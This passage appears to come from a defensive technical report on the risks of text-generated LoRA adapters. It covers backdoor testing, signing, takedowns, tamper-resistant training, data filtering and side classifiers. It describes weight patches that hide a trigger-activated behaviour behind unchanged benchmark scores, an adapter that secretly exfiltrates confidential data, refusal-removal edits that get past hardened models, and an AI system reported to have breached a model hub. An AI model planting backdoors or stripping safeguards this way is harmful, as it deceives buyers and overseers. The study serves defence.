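The host could go further and offer only a fixed menu of adapters. Pathmanathan and Huang's eight policies allow 256 combinations, and testing each with 330 requests would produce 84,480 answers, which is manageable as a one-time job. Customers would lose the freedom to describe any adapter they like, which is the point of a text-to-adapter system, but operators probably need only a menu for safety settings.

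### Tests that miss a trigger

A test for backdoors works best when it includes phrases close to the trigger. In Lelle's experiments, the backdoor responded to a family of similar phrases. The behavioural test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when its phrases overlapped with that family, and still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned ones, with no false alarms, when they didn't. A different trigger, made of common words, did not generalize to any other category of test phrase, and one of the test's two statistics stopped working entirely.

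In *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) showed in November that someone who checks a weight edit only for its promised benefit can miss a backdoor entirely. GPT-6 Astra had improved Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics by changing about 130,000 of its weights. Mendoza-Smith calculated new values for exactly those weights, intended to keep the improvement and also make the model print a harmless marker phrase whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt.

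| Test | Original repair | Repair with hidden marker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct answers | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| Marker appears, prompt has the exact tag | 0% | 94.7% |
| Marker appears, prompt has a similar tag | 0% | 0.4% |
| Marker appears, prompt has no tag | 0% | 0% |

The unedited model scored 7.7% on MATH-500, so a buyer who tested either version would see the large gain they had asked for. The one-point difference between the versions is within the margin of error. The marker appeared in responses to 268 of 283 tagged prompts, none of the 283 untagged prompts, and none of the 2,000 MATH-500 answers. It was slightly less selective on another set of prompts, where similar tags triggered it 6% of the time.

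Checking where the edit was or how many weights it changed wouldn't have helped either, because both versions change the same weights. Three more attempts with the same recipe gave similar results and cost an estimated $9 each, including tests. Mendoza-Smith presents this as proof that such a patch can exist, not as an estimate of how often one would arise, and leaves open whether anyone could detect it from the weights.

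An optimization program, not a hypernetwork, found the patch's values, and the patch was not a LoRA adapter. But there is little reason to expect adapters to have less room for a second behaviour, since a Text-to-LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B contains about 3.4 million numbers, roughly 26 times as many as the patch changed. Someone who only writes a description couldn't choose those numbers precisely enough to plant a marker, but the hypernetwork's developer might be able to train it to add the same hidden behaviour to every adapter. No one has demonstrated this, but because it may be possible, a host should test a downloaded generator at least as thoroughly as any single adapter.

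An accuracy score can show that an adapter does its job, but a buyer needs separate tests for what else it does. Refusal tests cover one important kind of unwanted behaviour, and output comparisons like Bulut's can reveal some hidden behaviours without using the trigger. Mendoza-Smith's patch might be harder to detect by comparing outputs, because it was built partly to match the original repair's output whenever the tag was absent.

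A host that is still unsure about an adapter after testing may be able to repair it instead of rejecting it. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a suspect adapter's effect on refusals, using small sets of harmful and harmless requests, without needing to know the trigger. The method reduced the success of five backdoor attacks on three base models while preserving ordinary performance. In the PEFTGuard study, a different repair cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, which is still a problem if an attacker can try repeatedly. Neither study covers generated adapters.

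### Adapters in combination

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that language model adapters that look safe alone can be unsafe when combined, and *LoRango* (2026) found the same for image generators. A host that loads several adapters at once should therefore test the combination it will run.

Combining adapters can also degrade a model when no attacker is involved. Aharon and colleagues used the simplest method to merge four public adapters that had passed their basic checks. The merged model scored 10.5 percentage points lower on GSM8K and 18.3 points lower on HumanEval, a programming test. Merging the same adapters more gently caused almost no loss, so the merging method and its settings belong in the test as well.

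A large collection has too many adapter combinations to test them all in advance, since 1,000 adapters form 499,500 pairs. A host can instead test each combination when somebody first requests it and store the result.

A single request can generate an adapter that combines several smaller ones. Doc-to-LoRA's adapter for a long document is a sum of smaller adapters, so a host should test the finished adapter rather than its parts. In Wen and colleagues' agents, adapters from many tasks can also be merged into one lasting change. Even if each adapter had passed a test separately, the host would need to test the agent again after the merge.

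## Signing adapters and tracing their origin

A safety test is useful only if the host loads the same adapter that it tested. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the file hasn't changed and show who issued it, but it can't show that the adapter is safe. Several companies now sign their complete models, but checking a signature before loading an adapter is still far from routine.

### How signing works

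The issuer starts by calculating a hash of each file with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing even one weight produces a completely different number, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

An adapter usually has at least two files, one with the matrices and one with settings such as the rank and scaling. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing such files together. The issuer lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest. If the manifest left out the settings file, someone could raise the scaling unnoticed.

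The issuer signs with a private key, which must stay secret, and recipients check the result with a matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

Verify(public key, manifest, signature) = valid or invalid

The issuer publishes the adapter with its signature and either the public key or a certificate, in which a recognized authority states that the key belongs to a particular person or organization. Before loading the adapter, the recipient checks that they trust the issuer, verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends running these checks just before the software loads the files into memory, since someone could alter them after the download.

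A valid signature proves that somebody with the issuer's private key signed the manifest and that the files still match it. The issuer could be dishonest or mistaken, and the adapter could still weaken refusals or contain a backdoor.

An issuer can also sign claims about how they made a model or how it performed on a test. A signed claim that an adapter refused 95% of harmful requests proves only who made the claim. But CoSAI points out that a recipient who finds the claim is false can stop trusting that issuer.

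Anyone who steals a long-lasting private key can sign anything in the owner's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping such a key. The signer proves their identity through an existing account or the identity of an automated job, and receives a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. A log stores the certificate and signature, so recipients can still verify the model after the certificate expires. A company can also check the log for models that an insider has signed in its name without permission.

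### What hubs and servers check

NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, its NIM serving software automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but customers must verify the signature themselves with a separate tool. Checksums catch damaged downloads, but they don't protect against an attacker who can replace both the model and the stored checksum.

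Other companies are at an earlier stage. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere had adopted model signing, while integration with more hubs was still on the project's roadmap.

Google's Kaggle has tried signing models automatically when users upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model under the uploader's account and shows the result to visitors. Uploaders have to do almost nothing, but the hub becomes responsible for confirming who signed, so someone who took it over might be able to sign files as any user. The log would still record these signatures.

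A hub takeover is a realistic concern. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华卫, 2026) reports that an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and took cloud credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models. If publishers had signed their models before uploading them, downloaders could have checked for themselves whether their copies had been altered.

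Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads. The site's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that a signed change is marked as verified if the signature matches a key on the user's account. Signing is optional, and a program that downloads adapters benefits only if its developer adds a signature check. In June 2026, the site also began to let automated build systems publish models without a stored password-like token, as its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced. This removes a secret that attackers could steal, but it doesn't sign the model.

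The site also scans every uploaded file for malware, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. This can catch malicious code, but a harmful adapter may contain only ordinary numbers.

Serving software does less to check where an adapter came from. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains how to load an adapter by name and location but includes no signature check. An operator can replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name, so the name alone doesn't identify which weights are in use. NVIDIA signs its own models, but the guide for its Dynamo platform, also titled *LoRA Adapters*, doesn't tell operators to verify adapters. It covers loading them from a local disk, cloud storage or Hugging Face, with no signature step.

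The software company Red Hat recommended in September 2026 that operators load only approved adapters when a server starts, keep them in a private store and identify each by its SHA-256 hash. This works without signatures for a short, fixed list, as long as the hashes come from a reliable source. Signatures become more useful when the list changes often, because an operator can approve an issuer once instead of every file. Red Hat notes that the tools for signing adapters already exist and that "the gap to close" is the discipline of using them.

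### Why downloaders need to know the issuer

In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) write that people are unusually willing to try adapters from strangers because an adapter requires few resources and can make a familiar base model better at a task. They found that an attacker could train one backdoored adapter and combine it with many useful adapters that others had shared. The combined versions kept both the useful skill and the backdoor.

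A malicious adapter can perform well on ordinary tasks, so poor performance is not a reliable warning sign. *JailbreakLoRA* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its malicious adapter improved performance on useful tasks by 16.5% on average and that its attack succeeded more often than earlier ones. Red Hat reproduced another case, in which an adapter for a pharmaceutical assistant handled ordinary requests normally but secretly forwarded confidential research to an outside address. The adapter forwarded data on both confidential test prompts and on neither of the two ordinary ones.

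Signatures can stop an attacker from passing off a poisoned copy as the original author's work. Combining two adapters changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches, and the attacker would have to sign the result under another name. Nothing prevents that, so a downloader who accepts any valid signature gets very little protection. The downloader needs an allowlist of issuers or files they have decided to trust.

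An allowlist wouldn't have to cover every adapter to be useful. Kliukovkin's census showed that a few adapters receive a large share of the downloads, so persuading a fairly small group of publishers to sign could protect many users. The other downloads would still be a problem, since someone looking for an unusual skill may find only adapters from unknown publishers.

### A record for each generated adapter

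A host can sign each adapter it generates, along with a record of how it made the adapter. The developer ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on GitHub, that signatures, build records and lists of components can all use the same underlying format. For a generated adapter, a useful record might contain the following:

| Recorded item | Use |
|---|---|
| Hash of the adapter | Confirms which file the record describes |
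| Version and hash of the generator | Finds other adapters from a faulty version |
| Hash of the base model | Stops the host from loading the adapter on the wrong model |
| The request, or a protected hash of it | Links the adapter to the text that produced it |
| Scaling, other settings and any random starting value | Lets the host generate the adapter again |
| Results of safety tests | Shows which checks the adapter passed, and when |

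Requests can contain private documents, so the host may prefer to sign a hash of the text and store the text separately. Someone could recover a short description from an ordinary hash by hashing likely sentences until one matched. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

An auditor can check such a record by generating the adapter again, whereas repeating a training run would be slow and expensive. But rounding differences between types of hardware could change the hash, and the auditor would then have to compare the matrices themselves and allow for tiny differences.

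A host could also accept outside adapters only if an approved generator had signed them. Users could then choose the description used to generate an adapter but couldn't edit its weights. This would exclude adapters trained to carry a backdoor and direct weight edits that suppress refusals.

The rule works only if the generator runs somewhere its users can't reach the private key. A person who runs a generator at home controls the whole computer and could sign any file with a key stored there. To accept adapters from home users, a host could have them submit the text description instead of the file, then generate the adapter itself.

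### Many files, bad requests and stolen keys

One generator running continuously, at half a second per adapter, would produce 172,800 adapters a day. Most might exist for a single conversation, but their signatures and records could last for years. OpenSSF was already concerned that an ordinary model could end up with more metadata files than model files, and has proposed a format that combines them.

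A host could reduce the number of signatures by signing one list of hashes per minute. Each signature would cover 120 adapters, and the host would need 1,440 signatures a day. When the generator passes an adapter straight to the model on the same machine, a signature adds little protection because an attacker has hardly any opportunity to replace the file, though the record is still useful for later investigation. Signing matters more when the host stores adapters or sends them to other machines.

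A trusted generator can also receive a harmful request. If it produces a harmful adapter, the signature will be valid and the record accurate, and a host that admits everything from that generator will load it. The record would help the host trace the request afterward. To stop the adapter from being loaded, the host would need to test its behavior first and sign it only if it passed.

Approving a generator means approving every adapter it will produce, including any hidden behavior that its developer trained it to add. A signature on the downloaded generator would identify the developer but wouldn't reveal that behavior.

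An on-demand generator has to sign around the clock, which leaves its signing key more exposed to theft than that of a software publisher that releases a model twice a year and can keep its key offline between releases. Short-lived certificates limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but an attacker may instead target the account or automated job that obtains the certificates. PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, warns publishers that a weakness in such a job can be as serious as stolen credentials.

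A forged entry would also be hard to notice among 172,800 genuine ones. The host could compare the signing log with the generator's list of requests and investigate any signature without a matching request. This wouldn't help if the attacker could change both records. If the host discovers a theft, it can use the dates in the log to reject adapters signed after the break-in without rejecting all the earlier ones.

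Signing adapters most helps hosts that load them for other people, because a host can enforce an allowlist. Downloaders can do the same on their own computers, but most probably won't unless their software checks signatures by default. Signing adds little for fine-tuning APIs, since customers don't supply weights, though the provider could use signed records to connect each finished model with its training data and test results. Neither signatures nor origin records affect a person who runs an open-weight model at home and wants to change it, because that person can turn off any check.

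### Hosting rules and takedowns

Sharing sites can also remove harmful files. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Many were still there in November. The count depends on tags that uploaders choose, so it leaves out unlabelled models. It also doesn't show how well the models work or separate complete models from adapters.

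Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face can also restrict machine-learning content case by case, using criteria its policy doesn't define.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The uploader still had another GLM-5.3 model on the site. Its refusals had been removed, and users could download it after accepting conditions. Other uploaders continued to advertise models for attacks. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

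The people he interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, said removing them just makes a model answer questions. Arditi, who worked on the original refusal-direction study, said he felt "a bit torn". The security researcher Alan Woodward accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and distributing the results to everyone.

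Woodward's distinction is the best argument for takedowns. Takedowns mostly affect people who would download a ready-made file but wouldn't go to the trouble of making one. Even then, the effect may be temporary, because files move between sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them.

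Takedowns would work even less well if a sentence were enough to produce a harmful adapter, though this problem is hypothetical for now. A site can block new uploads of a known file by its hash, but slightly different wording would usually produce an adapter with a different hash. The sentence could also spread through forums and private messages, which a model-sharing site doesn't control.

If it became a real one, removing the generator would probably achieve more than removing individual adapters, because there are far fewer generators and they take much more work to replace. People could still share copies, as they did with the banned image models, but each copy would work with only one base model. A takedown might therefore work best soon after release, before many people had copied the generator, and its effect could last longer if nobody trained a replacement for the next base model.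 But a general-purpose generator would have many legitimate users, and a rule against models designed for attacks wouldn't clearly cover it.

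## Making safeguards survive a weight change

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip screening and signing, so developers have also looked for safeguards that persist after the weights change. They can train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove, or leave dangerous knowledge out of its training. A host can also put the safeguard outside the weights that an adapter changes. The published tests of these methods use fine-tuning or direct edits, and none appears to use adapters generated from text.

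### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), in 2024. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests. TAR also rewards it for still refusing after an attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain the steps. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data, measures how much the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals, and then adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. In simplified notation:

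loss = average of L(attack(θ)) + λ × L_ordinary(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L measures the preference for harmful answers. The average is over all the simulated attacks. The second term penalizes any loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The aim is to find weights that fine-tuning can't easily return to harmful behavior. But training covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate, and these are short. In Kuo and colleagues' version, each attack lasted 4 to 16 steps (updates of the weights).

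SEAM, a 2025 method to defend against harmful fine-tuning, trains the model so that any change that improves harmful answers tends to make ordinary answers worse. An attacker could still remove the refusals but would end up with a damaged model.

Papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. In Hossain and colleagues' own tests, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 0.08 of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The researchers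 also applied TAR themselves to three models. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and didn't improve on the other two.

Hardening can work well against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned a defense called Booster for these conditions. Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any model's score below 0.82. Such defenses may therefore help a customer whose data happens to include a few harmful examples, even if they don't stop someone trying to remove the model's refusals. If generated adapters do weaken refusals by accident, the damage might be mild enough for a hardened model to resist, though no one has tested this.

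### Edits that need no fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tested whether TAR and SEAM would resist refusal-direction removal, which involves no fine-tuning. They tried 96 versions of the edit on protected copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many harmful requests succeeded with no edit, with the version that had worked best on a separate set of requests, and with at least one of the 96.

| Safeguard | Test set | No edit | One edit | Any of 96 edits |
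|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| TAR | AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 68% |
| TAR | HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 77% |

The last column overstates what one edited model would do, because it counts the best of 96 attempts at each request. The middle column is fairer, and there SEAM still fails on most requests in two of the three test sets. TAR held up better, but it let through 29% of HarmBench requests even before any edit. Another table in the paper gives lower best-of-96 figures for TAR, 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, so TAR's exact level of protection is uncertain.

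Developers can add this edit to the attacks they train against. When Kuo and colleagues did so, the edit's success rate fell by 10% to 20%. Young cites a similar defense that reduced the edit's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. But when Hossain and colleagues tested a model hardened against this kind of edit, other attacks still brought its harmfulness score above 0.74. A defense against one kind of weight change may do little against another, and none of these developers trained against generated adapters.

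### Are newer models harder to edit?

Newer models might resist refusal removal better even if their developers never trained them specifically to do so. Young tested this in November 2026 with an older and a newer model from each of four families, plus a smaller pair from Qwen. Most of the editing methods suppressed one or more refusal directions, but one used optimization without assuming that refusal has a direction. Each method had the same limited search budget for every model. Young then used WildGuard, a judging model, to count how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

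The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number after editing means more refusals survived in the newer model.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the optimized edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 and 3.1 (both 32B) | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) and 3.8 (27B) | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
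| Gemma 2 (27B) and 4 (31B) | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) and 3.5 (4B) | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

OLMo improved most clearly. Its two models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after direction-based edits. After the optimized edit, it still refused only 10.8% of requests, so it resisted one family of edits but not refusal removal in general. Mistral's newer model refused 18 percentage points more often than its predecessor before editing, but this advantage disappeared afterward. The results for the larger Qwen pair and for Gemma depended on the method. The optimized edit left far more refusals in the newer Qwen model than in the older one, but far fewer in the newer Gemma model than in its predecessor.

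Many of these differences could be due to chance. When Young repeated the ten edits on the small Qwen pair with a different random starting point, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14-point difference after the optimized edit vanished. Young estimated this variation in two ways, and only OLMo's increase after direction-based edits clearly exceeded both estimates.

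The results also depend on the judge. Across 42 edited models, searching whole answers for stock refusal phrases gave an average refusal rate of 39.9%, compared with 31.5% from WildGuard. Edited models often comply and then add a disclaimer near the end, which a phrase search counts as a refusal. The gap almost disappeared when Young searched only the first 100 tokens. A third judge, which looked for harmful answers instead of refusals, rated the newer of the larger Qwen models as more resistant to every method, whereas WildGuard found one exception. No one has checked these judgments against human labels, so it isn't clear which judge was right.

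The choice of requests can reverse a result. Gemma's small increase after direction-based edits came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled. On those requests, the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusals than the older one, but on the public test sets it kept 6.8 points fewer.

These figures measure how well a model resists a fixed amount of effort, not the most an attacker could achieve. Young's best edit of Qwen3.8-27B still refused 14.0% of requests, while a copy that someone else edited and published refused 1.4%.

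### Leaving the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use it. A developer can instead remove documents containing that knowledge from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for topics related to biological weapons. Their filter searched each document for terms on a list and sent those with at least two to a small classifier, which judged what the document was about. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so running it took under 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

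O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and some on the full dataset. The stricter filter dropped every document with enough listed terms, about 8% of the total, without using the classifier. The researchers evaluated the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered ones, and their general abilities were no worse.

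The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, even with more than ten times the fine-tuning that earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics.

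The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $100 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The experiment shows that filtering can make a small budget insufficient, but it doesn't show that filtering would withstand a large one.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. They trained small models on filtered text and, at regular intervals, adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured resistance by how many tokens of medical text a model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts in millions. Token-level filtering, the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removes individual words or parts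 of words instead of whole documents.

| Model parameters | Document filtering | Token-level filtering | Document filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the required text by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. This trend is encouraging, but Glarou and Jaggi used different settings for the largest model, so size may not explain all of the last increase. Suppression also did some damage to biology, the subject closest to medicine.

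Two million tokens is still very little, since training on them would take less than 15 minutes on one GPU at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning. It is also puzzling that document filtering alone lasted only 100,000 tokens here, when O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million. The models and subjects differ, but how each study measured resistance may matter most. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, without learning enough to answer medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi's results partly support this explanation. After about 16 million tokens, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than models with document filtering alone, long after they had caught up on predicting text.

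Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting good labels at scale as the main difficulty and describes an alternative in which developers steer unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training, then delete those weights. It cites earlier work in which this approach still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

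It is also unclear how well filtering works for other kinds of model. Evo 2 was trained on DNA data that excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on such genomes improved some of its risky abilities. The paper trains protein models of several sizes on filtered data to measure how much computing it takes to recover what the filtering removed.

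Few developers explain what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful content, but none said exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data but leaves filters for individual harms to future training runs.

Filtering would do little against most misuses that seem suited to generated adapters. A scam persona or a tool for sorting stolen messages relies on ordinary language skills, which no developer could remove without ruining the model.

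### Putting the knowledge back with a document

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because filtering had removed knowledge but not reading comprehension. Circuit breaking made models less likely to answer correctly even with the abstract, so combining it with filtering protects against more attacks. But no combination reliably prevented correct answers when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

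Giving a filtered model an adapter generated from a document would probably have much the same effect as putting the document in its prompt. This is an inference from two facts. Charakorn and colleagues meta-trained Doc-to-LoRA to imitate the base model with the document in its prompt, and a filtered model can make good use of a document supplied that way. The adapter would lose some of the document's information, probably more from a scientific paper, which is close to the material that a filter removes, than from a short passage.

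The adapter gives little advantage over pasting the document into the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find easily available information without the model. An adapter adds more when the material is too long for a prompt or when the user wants to combine many documents. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) merged adapters that Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE had generated from separate documents into one fixed-size adapter, and its method preserved more than simpler merging methods did. In principle, somebody could use this to rebuild a filtered subject one document at a time. However, a fixed-size adapter has limited room, and a collection of facts isn't the same as the broad understanding a model gets from training on thousands of related texts.

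Developers could meta-train the hypernetwork on only harmless documents, and it might then store a dangerous one just as well. Resistance to fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of dangerous text is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a generator trained on none.

Circuit breaking might give some protection here, though nobody has tested this either. Doc-to-LoRA reads each document through the base model, so if that model scrambles its internal representations of harmful topics, the hypernetwork would receive scrambled input.

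### Safeguards that run beside the model

A host can also run a separate classifier, which an adapter can't change. An input classifier labels each request as safe or unsafe before the model sees it, and an output classifier does the same for each answer. Suppose an adapter raises a model's harmful-compliance rate from 5% to 80%, and an input classifier misses 6.5% of harmful requests. If the classifier's misses have nothing to do with which requests the model would fulfil, the combined rate is

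0.065 × 0.80 = 0.052

or about 5%, the same as before the adapter. An output classifier would reduce it further.

Results for current classifiers vary widely. Aliev and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, missed 6.5% of the requests in AdvBench, 6.7% of those in HEx-PHI and 53.6% of those in BeaverTails. All three benchmarks are fixed lists of requests, and someone who could reword a request after each rejection would probably get more of them through.

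Aliev and colleagues designed HyperSafe to generate a side network for each fine-tuned model rather than rely on one classifier for all of them. The system runs 50 ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model and averages the activations at each layer to get a "fingerprint" of how that model now processes text. From this fingerprint, a hypernetwork generates a side network 3% to 4% of the main model's size. The side network reads the main model's activations on each request and scores the request from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the main model answers as usual.

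The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 22 harmless datasets. In each test, they trained the hypernetwork on 18 of the resulting models and tried it on the other four. The table shows averages for Llama-3-8B over 12 unseen models. It includes *Safety at One Shot*, the method that repairs a fine-tuned model's weights with a single safety example.

| Llama-3-8B | Task accuracy | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
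|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.7% | 4.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 69.3% | 22.4% |
| With the one-example repair | 54.0% | 0.7% |
| With HyperSafe | 68.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods restored safety, but repairing the weights lowered average accuracy by 15 points, while HyperSafe lowered it by less than one. Some tasks had larger drops with HyperSafe, such as sorting news articles, where accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. The same side networks also worked on models trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, where harmful answers fell from 14.6% to 0.1%.

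HyperSafe's advantage over Llama Guard is probably smaller than Aliev and colleagues' comparison suggests. They report harmful rates on BeaverTails of 53.6% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of those requests with no classifier, and adding one couldn't have raised that to 53.6%. Llama Guard's figure must be the share of requests it let through, while HyperSafe's is the share that ended in a harmful answer. If Llama Guard's misses were unrelated to whether the model complied, its comparable figure would be about 12% (0.536 × 0.224) on BeaverTails and about 1.5% on the other two test sets.

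When the researchers left models fine-tuned on general instructions out of the hypernetwork's training data, the harmful rate rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Generated adapters might differ from fine-tuned ones by more than those models differed from the rest, so a host would probably need to include some generated adapters in the training. Speed is another obstacle because making a side network takes up to a minute. A service that generated an adapter every half-second could need as many as 120 GPUs to keep up.

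HyperSafe's tests also cover only accidental damage. Its side network depends on the adapted model's activations, which an attacker's adapter could change. An independent classifier doesn't have this weakness.

*LoRA-Patch* describes a repair for backdoored adapters that also works while the model runs, without altering the adapter or the base model. Building the patch takes less than 20 seconds. On Llama-3-8B, five backdoor attacks succeeded 77% of the time on average without the patch and still succeeded 39% of the time with it. None of three other defenses got the average below 74%.

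Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can choose not to run the classifier, side network or runtime patch, because these are separate software. Hardened refusals and missing knowledge are the only safeguards that stay with a downloaded model, because they are properties of the weights.

### What a step count misses

Researchers usually report tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives, which is meant to represent an attacker's effort. But someone who uses a generated adapter doesn't run any fine-tuning steps. If a generator could produce an adapter that gets past a hardened model's refusals, a safeguard that survives 10,000 steps of fine-tuning might still fail in under a second.

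Users can generate an adapter without any training steps, but the generator itself must first be trained. For most generators, this meta-training runs through the base model, so a model hardened against fine-tuning might also slow meta-training or make the adapters worse. The hardening might not help much, because TAR protects against short runs of harmful fine-tuning, whereas meta-training is long and can use harmless data. This is all inference, since no one appears to have meta-trained a generator on a hardened model. But the edits that Kuo and colleagues tested also took no training steps, and they got through SEAM easily, so withstanding many fine-tuning steps clearly doesn't guarantee resistance to other kinds of weight change.

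Hardening could even make generators more attractive. By the earlier estimate, Doc-to-LoRA's 3,456,000 GPU-seconds of meta-training pay for themselves after about 7,400 adapters that would each take 465 seconds to train. If hardening made each of those training runs 20 times longer, the break-even point would fall to

3,456,000 / (20 × 465) ≈ 370

If hardening also made meta-training 20 times longer, the figure would stay at about 7,400. It therefore matters whether a defense slows meta-training as much as it slows ordinary fine-tuning, and a fine-tuning step count doesn't measure this.

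It would be more informative to report the total cost of getting a harmful result, with one-time and repeated costs kept separate:

cost per adapter = C_meta / N + c_gen

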